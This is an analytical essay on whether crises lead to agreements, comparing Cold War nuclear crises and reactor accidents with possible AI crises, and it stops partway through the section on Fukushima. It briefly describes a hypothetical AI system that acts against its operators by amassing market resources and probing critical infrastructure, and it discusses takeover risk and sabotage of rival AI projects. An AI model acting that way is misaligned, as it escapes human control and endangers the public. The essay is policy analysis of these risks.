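# Why nuclear crises produced agreements and whether AI crises would do the same

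## Nuclear crises, the agreements that followed, and what would count as an AI crisis

A nuclear crisis is a confrontation in which at least one side has nuclear weapons and leaders see a higher risk that someone will use them. The United States and the Soviet Union went through several during the Cold War. The best known, over Soviet missiles in Cuba, came in October 1962. Within a year the two governments had agreed on a direct communications link between their capitals, known as the hotline, and on a treaty banning most kinds of nuclear tests. Other crises ended without a signed agreement.

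People who expect governments to cooperate over artificial intelligence (AI) once something goes badly wrong often cite the events of 1962 and 1963. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) urged Washington and Beijing to copy the Cold War measures early, without waiting for "the AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis". The expectation that a crisis would lead to cooperation assumes that the missile crisis produced the agreements that followed it, and that an AI crisis would work in the same way.

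### The Cuban Missile Crisis

In July 1962 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, secretly agreed with Fidel Castro to place nuclear missiles in Cuba to deter a US invasion. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the launch sites on 14 October. The Joint Chiefs of Staff all wanted an air strike followed by an invasion, but President John F. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which he announced on national television on 22 October. He called it a "quarantine" because a blockade legally implies a state of war. American forces later moved to DEFCON 2, which meant that war involving the strategic bombers and missiles was imminent, according to the Office of the Historian's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*.

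In a letter on 26 October, Khrushchev offered to withdraw the missiles if Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba. A second letter the next day added a demand that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey, and the same day Kennedy's advisers learned that a U-2 had been shot down over Cuba. Kennedy replied to the first letter and ignored the second, while his brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters would also be removed. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal on 28 October. The Air Force dismantled the Jupiters in Turkey and Italy the following April, and according to the National Security Archive (2023), Air Force leaders did not know that the order was the result of a secret deal.

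### What the two agreements of 1963 required

Slow messages had made the crisis harder to manage. Soviet diplomats in Washington handed their cables to a telegraph runner, and Ruhl quotes the ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalling that the embassy could only pray the runner would not stop to chat with a girl on the way. On 20 June 1963, American and Soviet representatives in Geneva signed a memorandum that dealt with this problem.

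The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (reproduced with an official commentary by the Aerospace Corporation, 2021) provides for teleprinters, although popular accounts and the Office of the Historian describe a telephone. A telegraph circuit ran from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Moscow would write in Russian and Washington in English. Each government had to keep the link working continuously on its own territory and deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government.

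The memorandum imposed no other duties. Neither side had to send or answer a message in a crisis, and the text does not define the "time of emergency" for which it reserves the link. It also does not mention weapons, so Khrushchev could have shipped missiles to Cuba again without violating it.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963, went further. The parties agreed not to carry out any nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water, and not to encourage or take part in anyone else's. The ban also covers peaceful explosions because, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, the parties could not easily have distinguished them from weapons tests. Underground explosions remained legal as long as no radioactive debris crossed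 the border of the state that set them off. The treaty has no end date, but under the text transcribed in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, a party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests.

In his public address *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Kennedy acknowledged that the treaty would not reduce stockpiles, halt the production of weapons or restrict their use in war. It needed no inspectors or control posts, since it banned only tests that the United States could monitor by itself. Kennedy's *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963) added that the weapons laboratories would maintain an active programme, including underground tests. He was reassuring senators who feared falling behind, so he had a reason to understate the treaty's effects, but its text supports his account. The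 Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

The treaty also addressed the fear of radioactive fallout, which predated the missile crisis. In March 1954 an American test at Bikini atoll in the Pacific exploded with a force of about 15 megatons, almost double the prediction, and its fallout gave the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, radiation sickness. Talks on a test ban began the next year. The confrontation over Cuba mainly heightened the fear of war, which also motivated the treaty.

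### Arms control and confidence-building measures

The hotline is a confidence-building measure, which lowers the risk of misunderstanding without changing either side's capabilities. The Limited Test Ban Treaty is arms control, which Lamberth and Scharre define in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* as agreements by which states control the research, development, production, fielding or employment of weapons. The treaty fits this definition because it banned a way of developing weapons that Kennedy himself called cheaper and quicker than testing underground.

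The distinction between arms control and confidence-building measures was less clear in 1963. On the day the hotline agreement was signed, Kennedy (1963) called the hotline "a limited but practical step forward in arms control and disarmament". According to *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2024), the term "confidence-building measures" entered diplomatic language only in 1975, when 35 states meeting in Helsinki agreed to notify one another of major military activities.

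Legal form does not reliably identify confidence-building measures either. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) describes them as voluntary and non-binding. That fits the Helsinki notifications, but it fits the hotline memorandum less well, because each government accepted specific duties in it. A more useful test is whether anyone has to give up a capability, though some agreements are still borderline. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 restrains captains by forbidding each navy to simulate attacks on the other's ships, yet the Federation of American Scientists classes it as a confidence-building measure because it does not directly affect the size, weaponry or structure of either side's forces.

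The distinction matters because a government can sign a confidence-building measure without slowing down. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Lonergan points out that it would not restrain either country's AI development, shift the balance between them or let either side check that the other is keeping its word. The channel is therefore not proof that AI scares lead to restraint. Modest measures can, however, outlast ambitious ones. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) notes that the United States and Russia now have no arms control between them for the first time since 1972, while their agreements to give notice of missile launches have lasted.

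The table sets out the main US–Soviet agreements that come up in arguments about crises.

| Agreement | Signed | What the parties had to do | Kind | Crisis usually credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline memorandum | 20 June 1963 | Maintain a direct link and deliver messages promptly to heads of government | Confidence-building | Cuban Missile Crisis |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 5 August 1963 | Stop nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Arms control | Cuban Missile Crisis |
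| Accidents Measures Agreement | 30 September 1971 | Guard against accidental use; report unexplained nuclear incidents at once; give notice of test launches towards the other side | Confidence-building | None in particular |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | 25 May 1972 | Avoid collisions and mock attacks; meet every year to review incidents | Confidence-building | Naval collisions and near misses of the late 1960s |
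| Prevention of Nuclear War Agreement | 22 June 1973 | Consult urgently whenever a nuclear conflict threatens | Confidence-building | None in particular |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | 15 September 1987 | Open a centre in each capital to exchange notifications | Confidence-building | None in particular |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 8 December 1987 | Destroy all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Arms control | War scare of 1983, in some accounts |

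Several of these agreements had no obvious crisis behind them. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* traces the 1971 agreement to working groups at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the main US–Soviet negotiation on long-range weapons. The Aerospace Corporation's *Agreement to Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* records that the talks also produced an update of the hotline, signed the same day as the 1971 agreement. The narrative accompanying the 1973 *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War* begins with a conversation at the May 1972 Moscow summit. The two governments signed that agreement four months before the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, during which American forces went on nuclear alert, so the war could not have prompted it.

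The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* traces the 1987 centres to consultations with Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner and to the 1985 Geneva summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. These are short official histories, so the fact that they don't mention a crisis is only weak evidence that no crisis mattered.

Unlike the other agreements, the INF Treaty got rid of weapons. Its first article, in the text held by the Reagan Library (1987), obliges each party to eliminate its intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles, and the reference entry *INF Treaty* gives the range limits in the table. The Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* counts 2,692 missiles eliminated, 846 of them American and 1,846 Soviet, with on-site inspections to check. Some accounts link the treaty to the autumn of 1983, when a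 NATO exercise called Able Archer alarmed part of the Soviet leadership, but it came four years later, after a change of leader in Moscow.

### Three kinds of AI crisis

An AI crisis is an event that AI causes or worsens and that makes governments fear serious harm. The definition depends on governments' fear rather than the harm done, so it includes a near miss that frightens ministers and excludes a fatal accident that doesn't. People who work on AI policy use the term "warning shot" for an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future danger credible.

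A misuse crisis begins when people use AI to cause harm, for example when a terrorist group uses a model to help make and release a pathogen.

In a loss-of-control crisis, an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot readily stop it. Ruhl imagines China learning that a company in a third country has trained a system that is now amassing resources on the world's stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. China might want to call the United States, and the two governments might have only minutes to respond.

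The third possibility is that one state suddenly gains, or seems about to gain, a decisive strategic lead over another. Suppose Chinese intelligence reported that a new American model could find every Chinese missile submarine at sea. Beijing would have reason to fear losing its ability to retaliate, even though no one had attacked and nothing had malfunctioned.

Governments would have different reasons to cooperate in each of these cases. Misuse gives rival states a common enemy, unless one of them is responsible. A system out of control threatens its owners along with everyone else. A strategic advantage frightens the state that lacks it, but the state that holds it may see little to negotiate about, especially if its leaders believe that "whoever wins AI wins", a remark by Donald Trump that Lonergan quotes.

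Real events may not fit neatly into one category. In another of Ruhl's scenarios, an American autonomous weapon malfunctions in the South China Sea, and Washington wants to tell the Chinese military that the weapon's actions are unintended. That would start as a loss of control and could become a traditional nuclear crisis. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, lists the escalation of military conflicts as a separate risk, alongside terrorism and large accidents.

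### What is supposed to have made nuclear crises productive

Those who think that nuclear crises led to agreements usually point to four features.

Both leaders could see the danger. Kennedy had photographs of the launch sites and described the threat on television, and Khrushchev's letter of 26 October warned explicitly of thermonuclear catastrophe. Neither man could expect his own country to escape if the confrontation led to nuclear war, a condition known as mutual vulnerability.

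Nuclear weapons also belonged only to states, not to companies or private groups, and in 1962 two governments held nearly all of them. Lamberth and Scharre argue that arms control is easier when fewer countries need to take part, and that the Cold War made it easier because two superpowers could settle most things between them.

Leaders could commit their states to agreements. According to the Office of the Historian, the White House and the Kremlin handled the Cuban crisis with relatively little input from the bureaucracies that normally make foreign policy. The Jupiter deal shows how much leaders could agree to on their own, although Kennedy still needed the Senate's approval for the test ban.

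Finally, both governments had measures ready to adopt. Before the crisis, both had proposed better communications between leaders, and after eight years of talks on nuclear testing, negotiators in Moscow finished a treaty in only ten days.

Of these features, the visible danger is most closely tied to the crisis itself. The state monopoly and the authority of leaders were present throughout the Cold War, including during crises that produced no agreements, so on their own they cannot explain why 1962 turned out differently.

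People who weigh these features differently hold four views of what an AI crisis would do. Some think shared fear produces agreements, because leaders who have come close to disaster together will accept limits they had refused before. Others think preparation matters most. In their view, a crisis opens a policy window, a short period in which a problem, a workable solution and political will coincide, and governments then adopt whatever proposals already exist. Sceptics think states sign what suits their interests and a crisis changes the timing at most. A fourth group doubts the nuclear comparison altogether and expects AI crises to look more like cyberattacks or epidemics, in which governments struggle to establish what happened and whom to blame.

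## The view that shared fear produces agreements

Kennedy and Khrushchev knew before October 1962 that a nuclear war would be ruinous. On the view that shared fear produces agreements, the Cuban missile crisis made the danger vivid to both men, and each could see that the other felt it too. According to this view, they then began to see limits as protection for both sides rather than as concessions to an enemy.

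### Why vulnerability can make rivals cooperate

The political scientist Robert Jervis supplied much of the theory. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) observed that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer leave other states less safe. This problem, known as the security dilemma, can arise even when neither side wants a conflict. One of Jervis's examples is a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built a line, but not if neither did, and concluded that Britain should build one.

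Jervis used two games to describe the problem. In the Stag Hunt, every hunter does best if they all stay at their posts and catch the stag. Distrust is the only obstacle, because a hunter who suspects that another will run off after a rabbit should chase a rabbit too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so in a single round both defect and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

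In either game, Jervis argued, cooperation becomes more likely if both sides gain more from it, if a side that cooperates alone loses less, or if exploiting a cooperative rival brings smaller gains. It also becomes more likely if both sides lose more from mutual defection, or if each is more confident that the other will cooperate. A frightening crisis could strengthen the last two conditions, because leaders see how much they could lose from their rivalry and see that their counterparts recognize this too.

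A decade later, Jervis's *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* explained how nuclear war raised that cost in an unusual way. The devastation would be enormous, it could come within hours or days, and neither side would escape it. The last point matters most for cooperation. The Second World War was also very destructive, but Britain and France were still better off fighting than letting the Nazis win. After an all-out nuclear war, even the nominal winner would wish it had made the concessions needed to avoid the war. Following earlier strategists, Jervis called this "mutual kill" to distinguish it from "overkill".

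Mutual vulnerability also makes trust less risky. A state that can retaliate after any attack keeps its deterrent even if a rival cheats and builds some extra missiles. Jervis thought cooperation was most likely when being cheated would do a state little harm and a breakdown of cooperation would do it a lot, and mutual deterrence comes close to meeting those conditions. It is much less clear that a state could tolerate being cheated in an agreement on AI.

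A well-known problem for the theory is that nuclear rivals kept competing. Sarkar's *Who and What Made the Revolution that Failed?* sets out the political scientist Brendan Green's argument that they should have stopped if the certainty of mutual destruction made competition pointless. Vulnerability alone therefore can't be enough to end competition. Defenders can answer with a point Jervis made in 1978, that leaders act on the vulnerability they feel, which may differ from their actual vulnerability. After the missiles left Cuba, the United States and the Soviet Union were about as exposed as they had been a year earlier, so if the crisis changed anything, it changed how exposed their leaders felt.

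### What Kennedy and Khrushchev said

Khrushchev was already appealing to a shared danger during the crisis. In his message of 26 October (Khrushchev, 1962, *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*), he compared the confrontation to a knotted rope that would tighten the harder the two men pulled, until neither could untie it. He wrote that only lunatics or suicides would attack knowing that the other side would reply in kind. Jervis reads the passage as an attempt to reassure Kennedy that he had no need to strike first.

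On 28 October, the day Khrushchev announced the withdrawal, both leaders turned to arms control. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on their messages, Khrushchev wanted to continue discussing disarmament and a ban on nuclear weapons. Kennedy replied that they might make real progress "as we step back from danger" and named a test ban among his priorities.

Six weeks later, Khrushchev (1962), in *Report by Nikita Khrushchov to the Supreme Soviet*, told the Soviet legislature that reason had won. If both governments had refused to compromise, he said, they would have been like two billy goats that meet on a bridge, lock horns and fall into the ravine. He added that millions of Americans now felt for the first time how close nuclear war was, and understood that their territory wasn't safe. The following week he wrote to Kennedy that the end of the Cuban crisis had made it possible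 to solve "a far simpler question", how to end nuclear tests. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, answered that perhaps only those responsible for these weapons fully realised what their use would do.

Kennedy made the argument most fully in June, in *American University Commencement* (Kennedy, 1963). He said that in a total war the two strongest countries would be the main targets and all they had built "would be destroyed in the first 24 hours", so both had a deep interest in halting the arms race. He thought even the most hostile nations would keep treaties that served their own interests, and only those, so he wasn't counting on goodwill. In the same speech he endorsed the direct line to Moscow and announced new talks on a test ban. Agreements on both followed within eight weeks.

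Khrushchev said much the same in private, where he had no American audience to impress. On 30 October he told the Czechoslovak leader Antonín Novotný that "this time we really were on the verge of war", according to minutes in the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). The private remark is useful because politicians' speeches are weak evidence of their motives, and Khrushchev had a retreat to justify.

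Fear may have brought the two leaders back to the negotiations, but the letters also show that it did not settle the terms. The Americans wanted to inspect eight to ten suspicious tremors on Soviet territory each year to make sure they weren't underground tests, and Khrushchev offered two or three inspections. The leaders never agreed on a number, so they left underground tests out of the treaty.

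### An illustration with numbers

A small example shows when fear of a shared disaster changes what a state should do. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for nuclear weapons or AI.

Two states choose simultaneously, and only once, between restraint and racing. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each racer also adds a probability *q* of a disaster that would reduce each state's payoff by *L* = 20, so each racer lowers both states' expected payoffs by *qL*.

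If the other state holds back, restraint is worth 3 and racing is worth 4 − *qL*, so restraint is at least as good once *qL* reaches 1, or *q* reaches 5%. If the other state races, restraint is worth −*qL* and racing is worth 2 − 2*qL*, so restraint is better only when *qL* exceeds 2, or *q* exceeds 10%.

| *q* | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | A state's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
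| 2% | 3 | 3.6 | −0.4 | 1.2 | Race, whatever the other does |
| 7% | 3 | 2.6 | −1.4 | −0.8 | Do what the other does |
| 12% | 3 | 1.6 | −2.4 | −2.8 | Hold back, whatever the other does |

At 2% the states are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and at 7% they are in a Stag Hunt, where each would hold back if it trusted the other enough. By holding back, a state gains 0.4 if the other does the same and loses 0.6 if the other races, so it needs to be at least 60% confident that the other will hold back. Hotlines and inspections could help at 7% by raising that confidence, but at 2% they would make no difference to the choice.

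Now suppose that a scare convinces only one government that *q* has risen from 2% to 7%. The other still thinks the risk is 2% and races regardless. The frightened government sees this, compares −1.4 with −0.8, and races too. Both still race, even though one is now badly worried. If the worried government thought the risk was 12%, it would hold back while its rival raced, which would not be an agreement either.

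Whether fear produces restraint depends on the gain from racing as well as the danger. If racing alone is worth 8 instead of 4, a state does better to match its rival's restraint only once *qL* reaches 5, so the first threshold rises from 5% to 25%. The other threshold stays at 10%. Between 10% and 25%, each state wants to race if its rival will hold back and to hold back if its rival will race. This is the game of Chicken, which Jervis warned can result from heavy shared losses. Each side tries to convince the other that it will never give way, so within that range more fear can lead to more brinkmanship.

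### The argument applied to AI

Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Graham Allison, who wrote a classic study of the missile crisis, made a prominent case for applying this history to AI. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), they argued that Washington and Moscow discovered "islands of shared interests" even while trying to defeat each other. Neither wanted the bomb to spread to more countries or to terrorists. By 1962 American intelligence estimated that Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans even after a successful US first strike. As leaders absorbed such facts, each side learned to limit itself. Kissinger and Allison thought the United States and China could do the same, because only those two countries could train the most advanced models, and they urged Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to discuss the dangers face to face.

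They hoped for guidelines against the most dangerous uses and advances, but they didn't expect fear to stop the technology. They dismissed calls for a pause because, they wrote, no great power had ever given up a technology that it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has focused on the danger closest to Jervis's mutual kill, an AI system that takes control away from people. In a July 2025 interview in Shanghai, reported in Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*, he said that people cooperate when their interests align, that all countries want to prevent a takeover, and that any country that found a way to do so would gladly share it. MIT Sloan quotes him as saying earlier that everyone is "in the same boat".

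Loss of control fits the theory well, but Hinton's argument covers less than it may seem to. A government can dread an AI takeover and still believe its own engineers will prevent one. And sharing a safety method doesn't require anyone to slow down. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) gives a precedent for such sharing. The United States shared the technology for permissive action links, the coded locks that restrict access to nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union because a country is safer if its enemy's weapons have locks.

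This kind of sharing could even weaken the case for restraint. In the illustration, suppose two states are holding back when *q* is 7%, and a shared safety method cuts *q* to 2%. Both would then race, and each would end up with 1.2 instead of 3. If they had already been racing, the method would leave both better off.

Advocates of an AI hotline ask for less. Ruhl would pair the hotline with an agreement modelled on the 1971 accidents measures, under which each country might give notice of major training runs. Ruhl writes that the existing military line between Washington and Beijing reportedly helped in 2020, when American officials learned that the Chinese military feared an attack and used the line to reassure it. But China ignored the crisis lines during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese spy balloon. Ruhl sees this as a reason to build the habit of crisis communication that the superpowers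 developed as a result of the missile crisis. The incident channel of September 2026 has not yet produced such a habit.

Kissinger, Allison and Ruhl all want governments to learn from the Cuban missile crisis without going through a similar one. The history only partly supports this hope. American and Soviet leaders had known for years what hydrogen bombs could do but had not agreed on a test ban. If it took a near-disaster to move them, briefings about AI may not be enough, particularly while experts disagree about how large the danger is.

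### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rivals can restrain each other without first fearing the same accident. Suppose one state races to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It endangers every other state if it loses control of the system, and may be able to dominate them if it keeps control. Its rivals have a reason to stop the project either way, and they could do so by secretly degrading the training runs, attacking the data centre with malware or, at the extreme, bombing it. Since every government knows this, none dares to make an open bid for dominance.

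The three call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and they think the leading AI powers are already in it. To keep it stable, they propose that states make clear how they would respond to particular actions, build data centres far from cities and allow some transparency about what happens inside them. Rivals would probably have to negotiate at least the transparency.

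In the illustration, the threat of sabotage lowers the value of racing alone. If a state expects its rival to wreck the project, so that racing alone is worth less than 3, it does better to hold back when its rival does, even when *q* is zero. Governments would not have to agree on how likely an AI disaster is, which is an advantage over Hinton's argument.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence would slow both sides, but argues that it risks military escalation. The risk grows as developers secure their projects, because if hackers and saboteurs could no longer get in, a state could enforce the arrangement only by threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

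The comparison with nuclear deterrence strengthens this objection. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. Under MAIM, a state would have to attack first, in peacetime, based on an intelligence estimate about a rival's software. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. A government planning a race for superintelligence might reasonably guess that its rivals would hold back too.

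### Whether both sides learn the same lesson

If shared fear produces agreements, even a large shock will not lead to one unless both governments draw the same conclusion from it. Suppose an American company briefly loses control of an AI system. If Chinese leaders conclude that American engineers are careless, they have no new reason to limit China's own systems. On this view, an agreement is most likely if leaders on both sides conclude that the accident could have happened in either country.

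A crisis in which one side suddenly gains a strategic advantage should be the least likely to produce an agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson draws on the early 1960s to call for a new détente based on AI arms control, but much of his evidence concerns fear on one side. He discusses Mythos, an Anthropic model that found a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system used to run firewalls. He expected the United States to have such a model for at least six months before China did. He considers Beijing's insecurity rational and thinks China might respond by trying to gain control of Taiwan's chip factories. In Washington, Donald Trump postponed an order on voluntary reviews of new models in May 2026, saying that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want anything to get in the way. He signed a weaker version in June.

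Fear of falling behind also raises how confident a state must be in its rival's restraint before it will hold back itself. If the payoff for holding back alone in the illustration falls from 0 to −4, a state would have to be 92% confident at a *q* of 7%, up from 60%. It would need still more confidence if it thought the winner would keep its lead for good. An AI incident could easily raise both fear of an accident and fear of defeat, because a system that does something alarming has also shown what it can do.

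News coverage can turn a warning meant for everyone into a comparison between countries. In November 2026, the Chinese news site 观察者网 translated an American television interview in which Hinton said that superintelligence might be only a few years away and that nobody knew how to control it. The site's headline was *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* ("China's understanding of AI is much deeper than the US government's").

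The missile crisis fits the prediction less well than the leaders' speeches suggest. Khrushchev also told Novotný, "I am of the opinion that we won", because he had extracted a promise not to invade Cuba. About two weeks after the crisis, a Pentagon study concluded that the threat of serious military action had forced the Soviets to back down. The study was written without knowledge of the secret deal over the missiles in Turkey, as the National Security Archive points out. Each side could thus believe that its own strength had worked, and that belief gives little reason to compromise.

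Defenders of the view can reply that Kennedy and Khrushchev knew about the deal, had frightened each other, and had the power to sign an agreement. That is plausible, but it narrows the prediction to cases where both leaders share the fear and can act on it even when their own officials have learned something else. It also makes the view easy to defend after the fact, since a historian can usually attribute an agreement to a shared lesson and a failure to the lack of one. A fair test would have to establish what each government had concluded from a crisis before checking whether they signed an agreement.

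## The view that preparation decides what a crisis produces

People who think preparation decides the outcome believe a crisis can produce an agreement if rival governments feel for a few weeks or months that they must do something, and if officials, scientists or campaigners have already worked out a proposal that both sides can accept. These conditions are easier for leaders to meet than those in the theory of shared fear, because the governments need not draw the same lesson from the crisis.

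### Kingdon's three streams

The political scientist John Kingdon gave this idea its standard form in 1984. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), he built on the older "garbage can" theory, in which organisations contain "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer". Kingdon thought that governments notice problems, compare remedies and pick one in three separate streams, rather than one after another.

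The problem stream consists of the things people currently think need fixing, and a disaster can add to it overnight. The solution stream consists of proposals that specialists draft and revise, often for years and with no prospect of adoption. The politics stream consists of public mood, changes of government and pressure from organised interests. A policy window opens when all three streams come together.

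The streams can develop in any order. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) conclude that specialists may have to produce a solution before anyone in power cares about the problem, because attention usually moves elsewhere before officials can work out options from scratch. Most policy windows close without being used.

Someone also has to connect the streams, and Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They spend time, energy and money on a proposal, and when a window opens they present it as the solution to whatever has just gone wrong. A policy entrepreneur can be a minister, an international official or a lobbyist.

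Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, points out that the framework's concepts are flexible enough to fit most situations, and that most scholars apply them superficially. If a crisis produces no agreement, people can always say afterwards that the politics weren't right. Testing the idea requires looking at what was ready before the crisis and what governments then did with it.

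Civil disasters such as reactor accidents are good for testing this view because people can measure the damage. Nuclear confrontations are hard to rank by severity, since nobody knows exactly how close the superpowers came to war in 1962.

| Event | Damage and reach | What already existed | Who convened the talks | International result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Partial meltdown; no significant release outside the plant | Voluntary safety codes; model agreements on emergency help | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Voluntary guidelines, 1984 and 1985 |
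| Ozone hole, reported May 1985 | Thinning of a layer that protects every country | A framework treaty of March 1985 | UN Environment Programme (UNEP) | Binding Montreal Protocol, September 1987 |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | About 116,000 people evacuated that year; fallout across Europe | The guidelines of 1984 and 1985 | IAEA | Two binding conventions, September 1986 |
| Fukushima, March 2011 | Top severity rating, like Chernobyl; 80,000 people evacuated; little harm abroad | The Chernobyl conventions and a 1994 treaty on nuclear safety | IAEA | Voluntary action plan, September 2011 |

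### From Three Mile Island to Chernobyl

On 28 March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and partly melted. It was the first major accident at a civilian nuclear power station. Nobody was physically injured, but about 140,000 people left the area. President Jimmy Carter set up a commission, whose report led to reforms in operator training and emergency planning. The American nuclear industry created its own body to inspect plants and share reports of mishaps.

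The harm stayed inside the United States, and most governments treated the accident as an American matter they could learn from. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, had both superpowers as members. Fischer's *History of the IAEA* reports that the agency's director general, Sigvard Eklund, recommended two international conventions, one requiring states to give prompt notice of an accident and the other covering emergency help. The agency's governing board rejected both because it thought clear guidelines would be enough.

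The United States tried again in 1981 with a convention on emergency help. *International Response To Nuclear Power Reactor Safety Concerns* (1985), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, describes the practical problems such a treaty would solve. A country that sent engineers abroad might be sued if their advice made things worse. The two governments would also have to agree on who gave orders and who paid. Three Mile Island had drawn in almost 2,000 technical staff within two weeks, and in 1982, 44 of 56 countries told the IAEA that they might not be able to handle a major accident alone.

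Some European governments still doubted that they needed a convention. In June 1982, 54 experts from 31 countries and two international organisations accepted the substance of the American proposal but advised against making it a treaty, because negotiating one could take too long. The IAEA published the result as non-binding guidelines in January 1984, and a year later it added a second set on reporting accidents whose effects might cross borders. The GAO report of 30 September 1985 found that most countries were unwilling to make firmer commitments.

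Seven months later, on 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. Moscow said nothing until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. On 21 May the IAEA's board asked for two draft agreements, one on notification and one on assistance, that took account of the existing guidelines on each. According to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*, experts from 62 countries had finished both by mid-August. The agency's members adopted them on 26 September. The notification convention came into force a month later, which Fischer calls a speed record for agreements between governments.

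This is close to a controlled comparison, because the same organisation put much the same two ideas to much the same governments before and after a disaster. Governments that had refused beforehand agreed afterwards, and they finished in five months a job that experts had feared would drag on. The earlier drafting shaped both the content and the speed of the agreements, but it did not make governments want them. Nothing in 1985 suggested that they would have signed without the explosion.

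Collins, Emmerson and Phuong (1986), who all worked for the IAEA, reviewed these arrangements in *Information exchange and mutual emergency assistance* just as governments were adopting the conventions. They asked why countries that stood to gain from formal arrangements had avoided them for so long. Part of their answer was that officials thought guidance was good to have but would probably never be needed, and left it unused. The IAEA had circulated model agreements on emergency help as early as 1967, so some of this work was done almost twenty years before governments adopted the conventions.

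Having a text ready was not enough by itself to make it binding, even after Chernobyl. The IAEA had been writing detailed codes and guides for the siting, design and operation of reactors since 1974, but governments did not make them binding in 1986. At the same meeting that adopted the two conventions, they agreed that each country was responsible for the safety of its own nuclear industry. When work on a nuclear safety treaty began in 1992, the drafters left the codes out because they did not want to lock in standards that would need to change.

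The conventions that did pass resemble the hotline more than the test ban. They set rules for what governments report and how they arrange help, but don't restrict the reactors governments may build or run. Chernobyl therefore supports only the claim that a shock can quickly turn a prepared measure into law when the measure puts little burden on governments. A prepared measure that would constrain them may still fail.

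### Fukushima and the treaty that was not amended

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 knocked out power and cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and fuel in its reactors melted. The accident has the same top rating as Chernobyl on the international severity scale, although most of the fallout landed in Japan or the Pacific. The IAEA again convened the talks, at a ministerial conference in June.

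By September the IAEA's 151 members had approved a plan of voluntary measures. Eco-Business' *IAEA states back post-Fukushima nuclear safety plan* reported that Germany, France, Switzerland, Canada and several others were disappointed that the plan was not stricter. The French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, wanted mandatory safety inspections. The United States, China, India and Pakistan opposed them and insisted that safety was the responsibility of national authorities.

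Switzerland then proposed an amendment to the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety in December 2013. It would have required new plants to be designed to avoid releases that cause long-term contamination outside the site. The same objectives would have applied to existing plants, which could be expensive for any country with old reactors. Two-thirds of the parties voting in 2014 agreed to hold a conference on the amendment, but the conference worked by consensus, so a minority could block the text.

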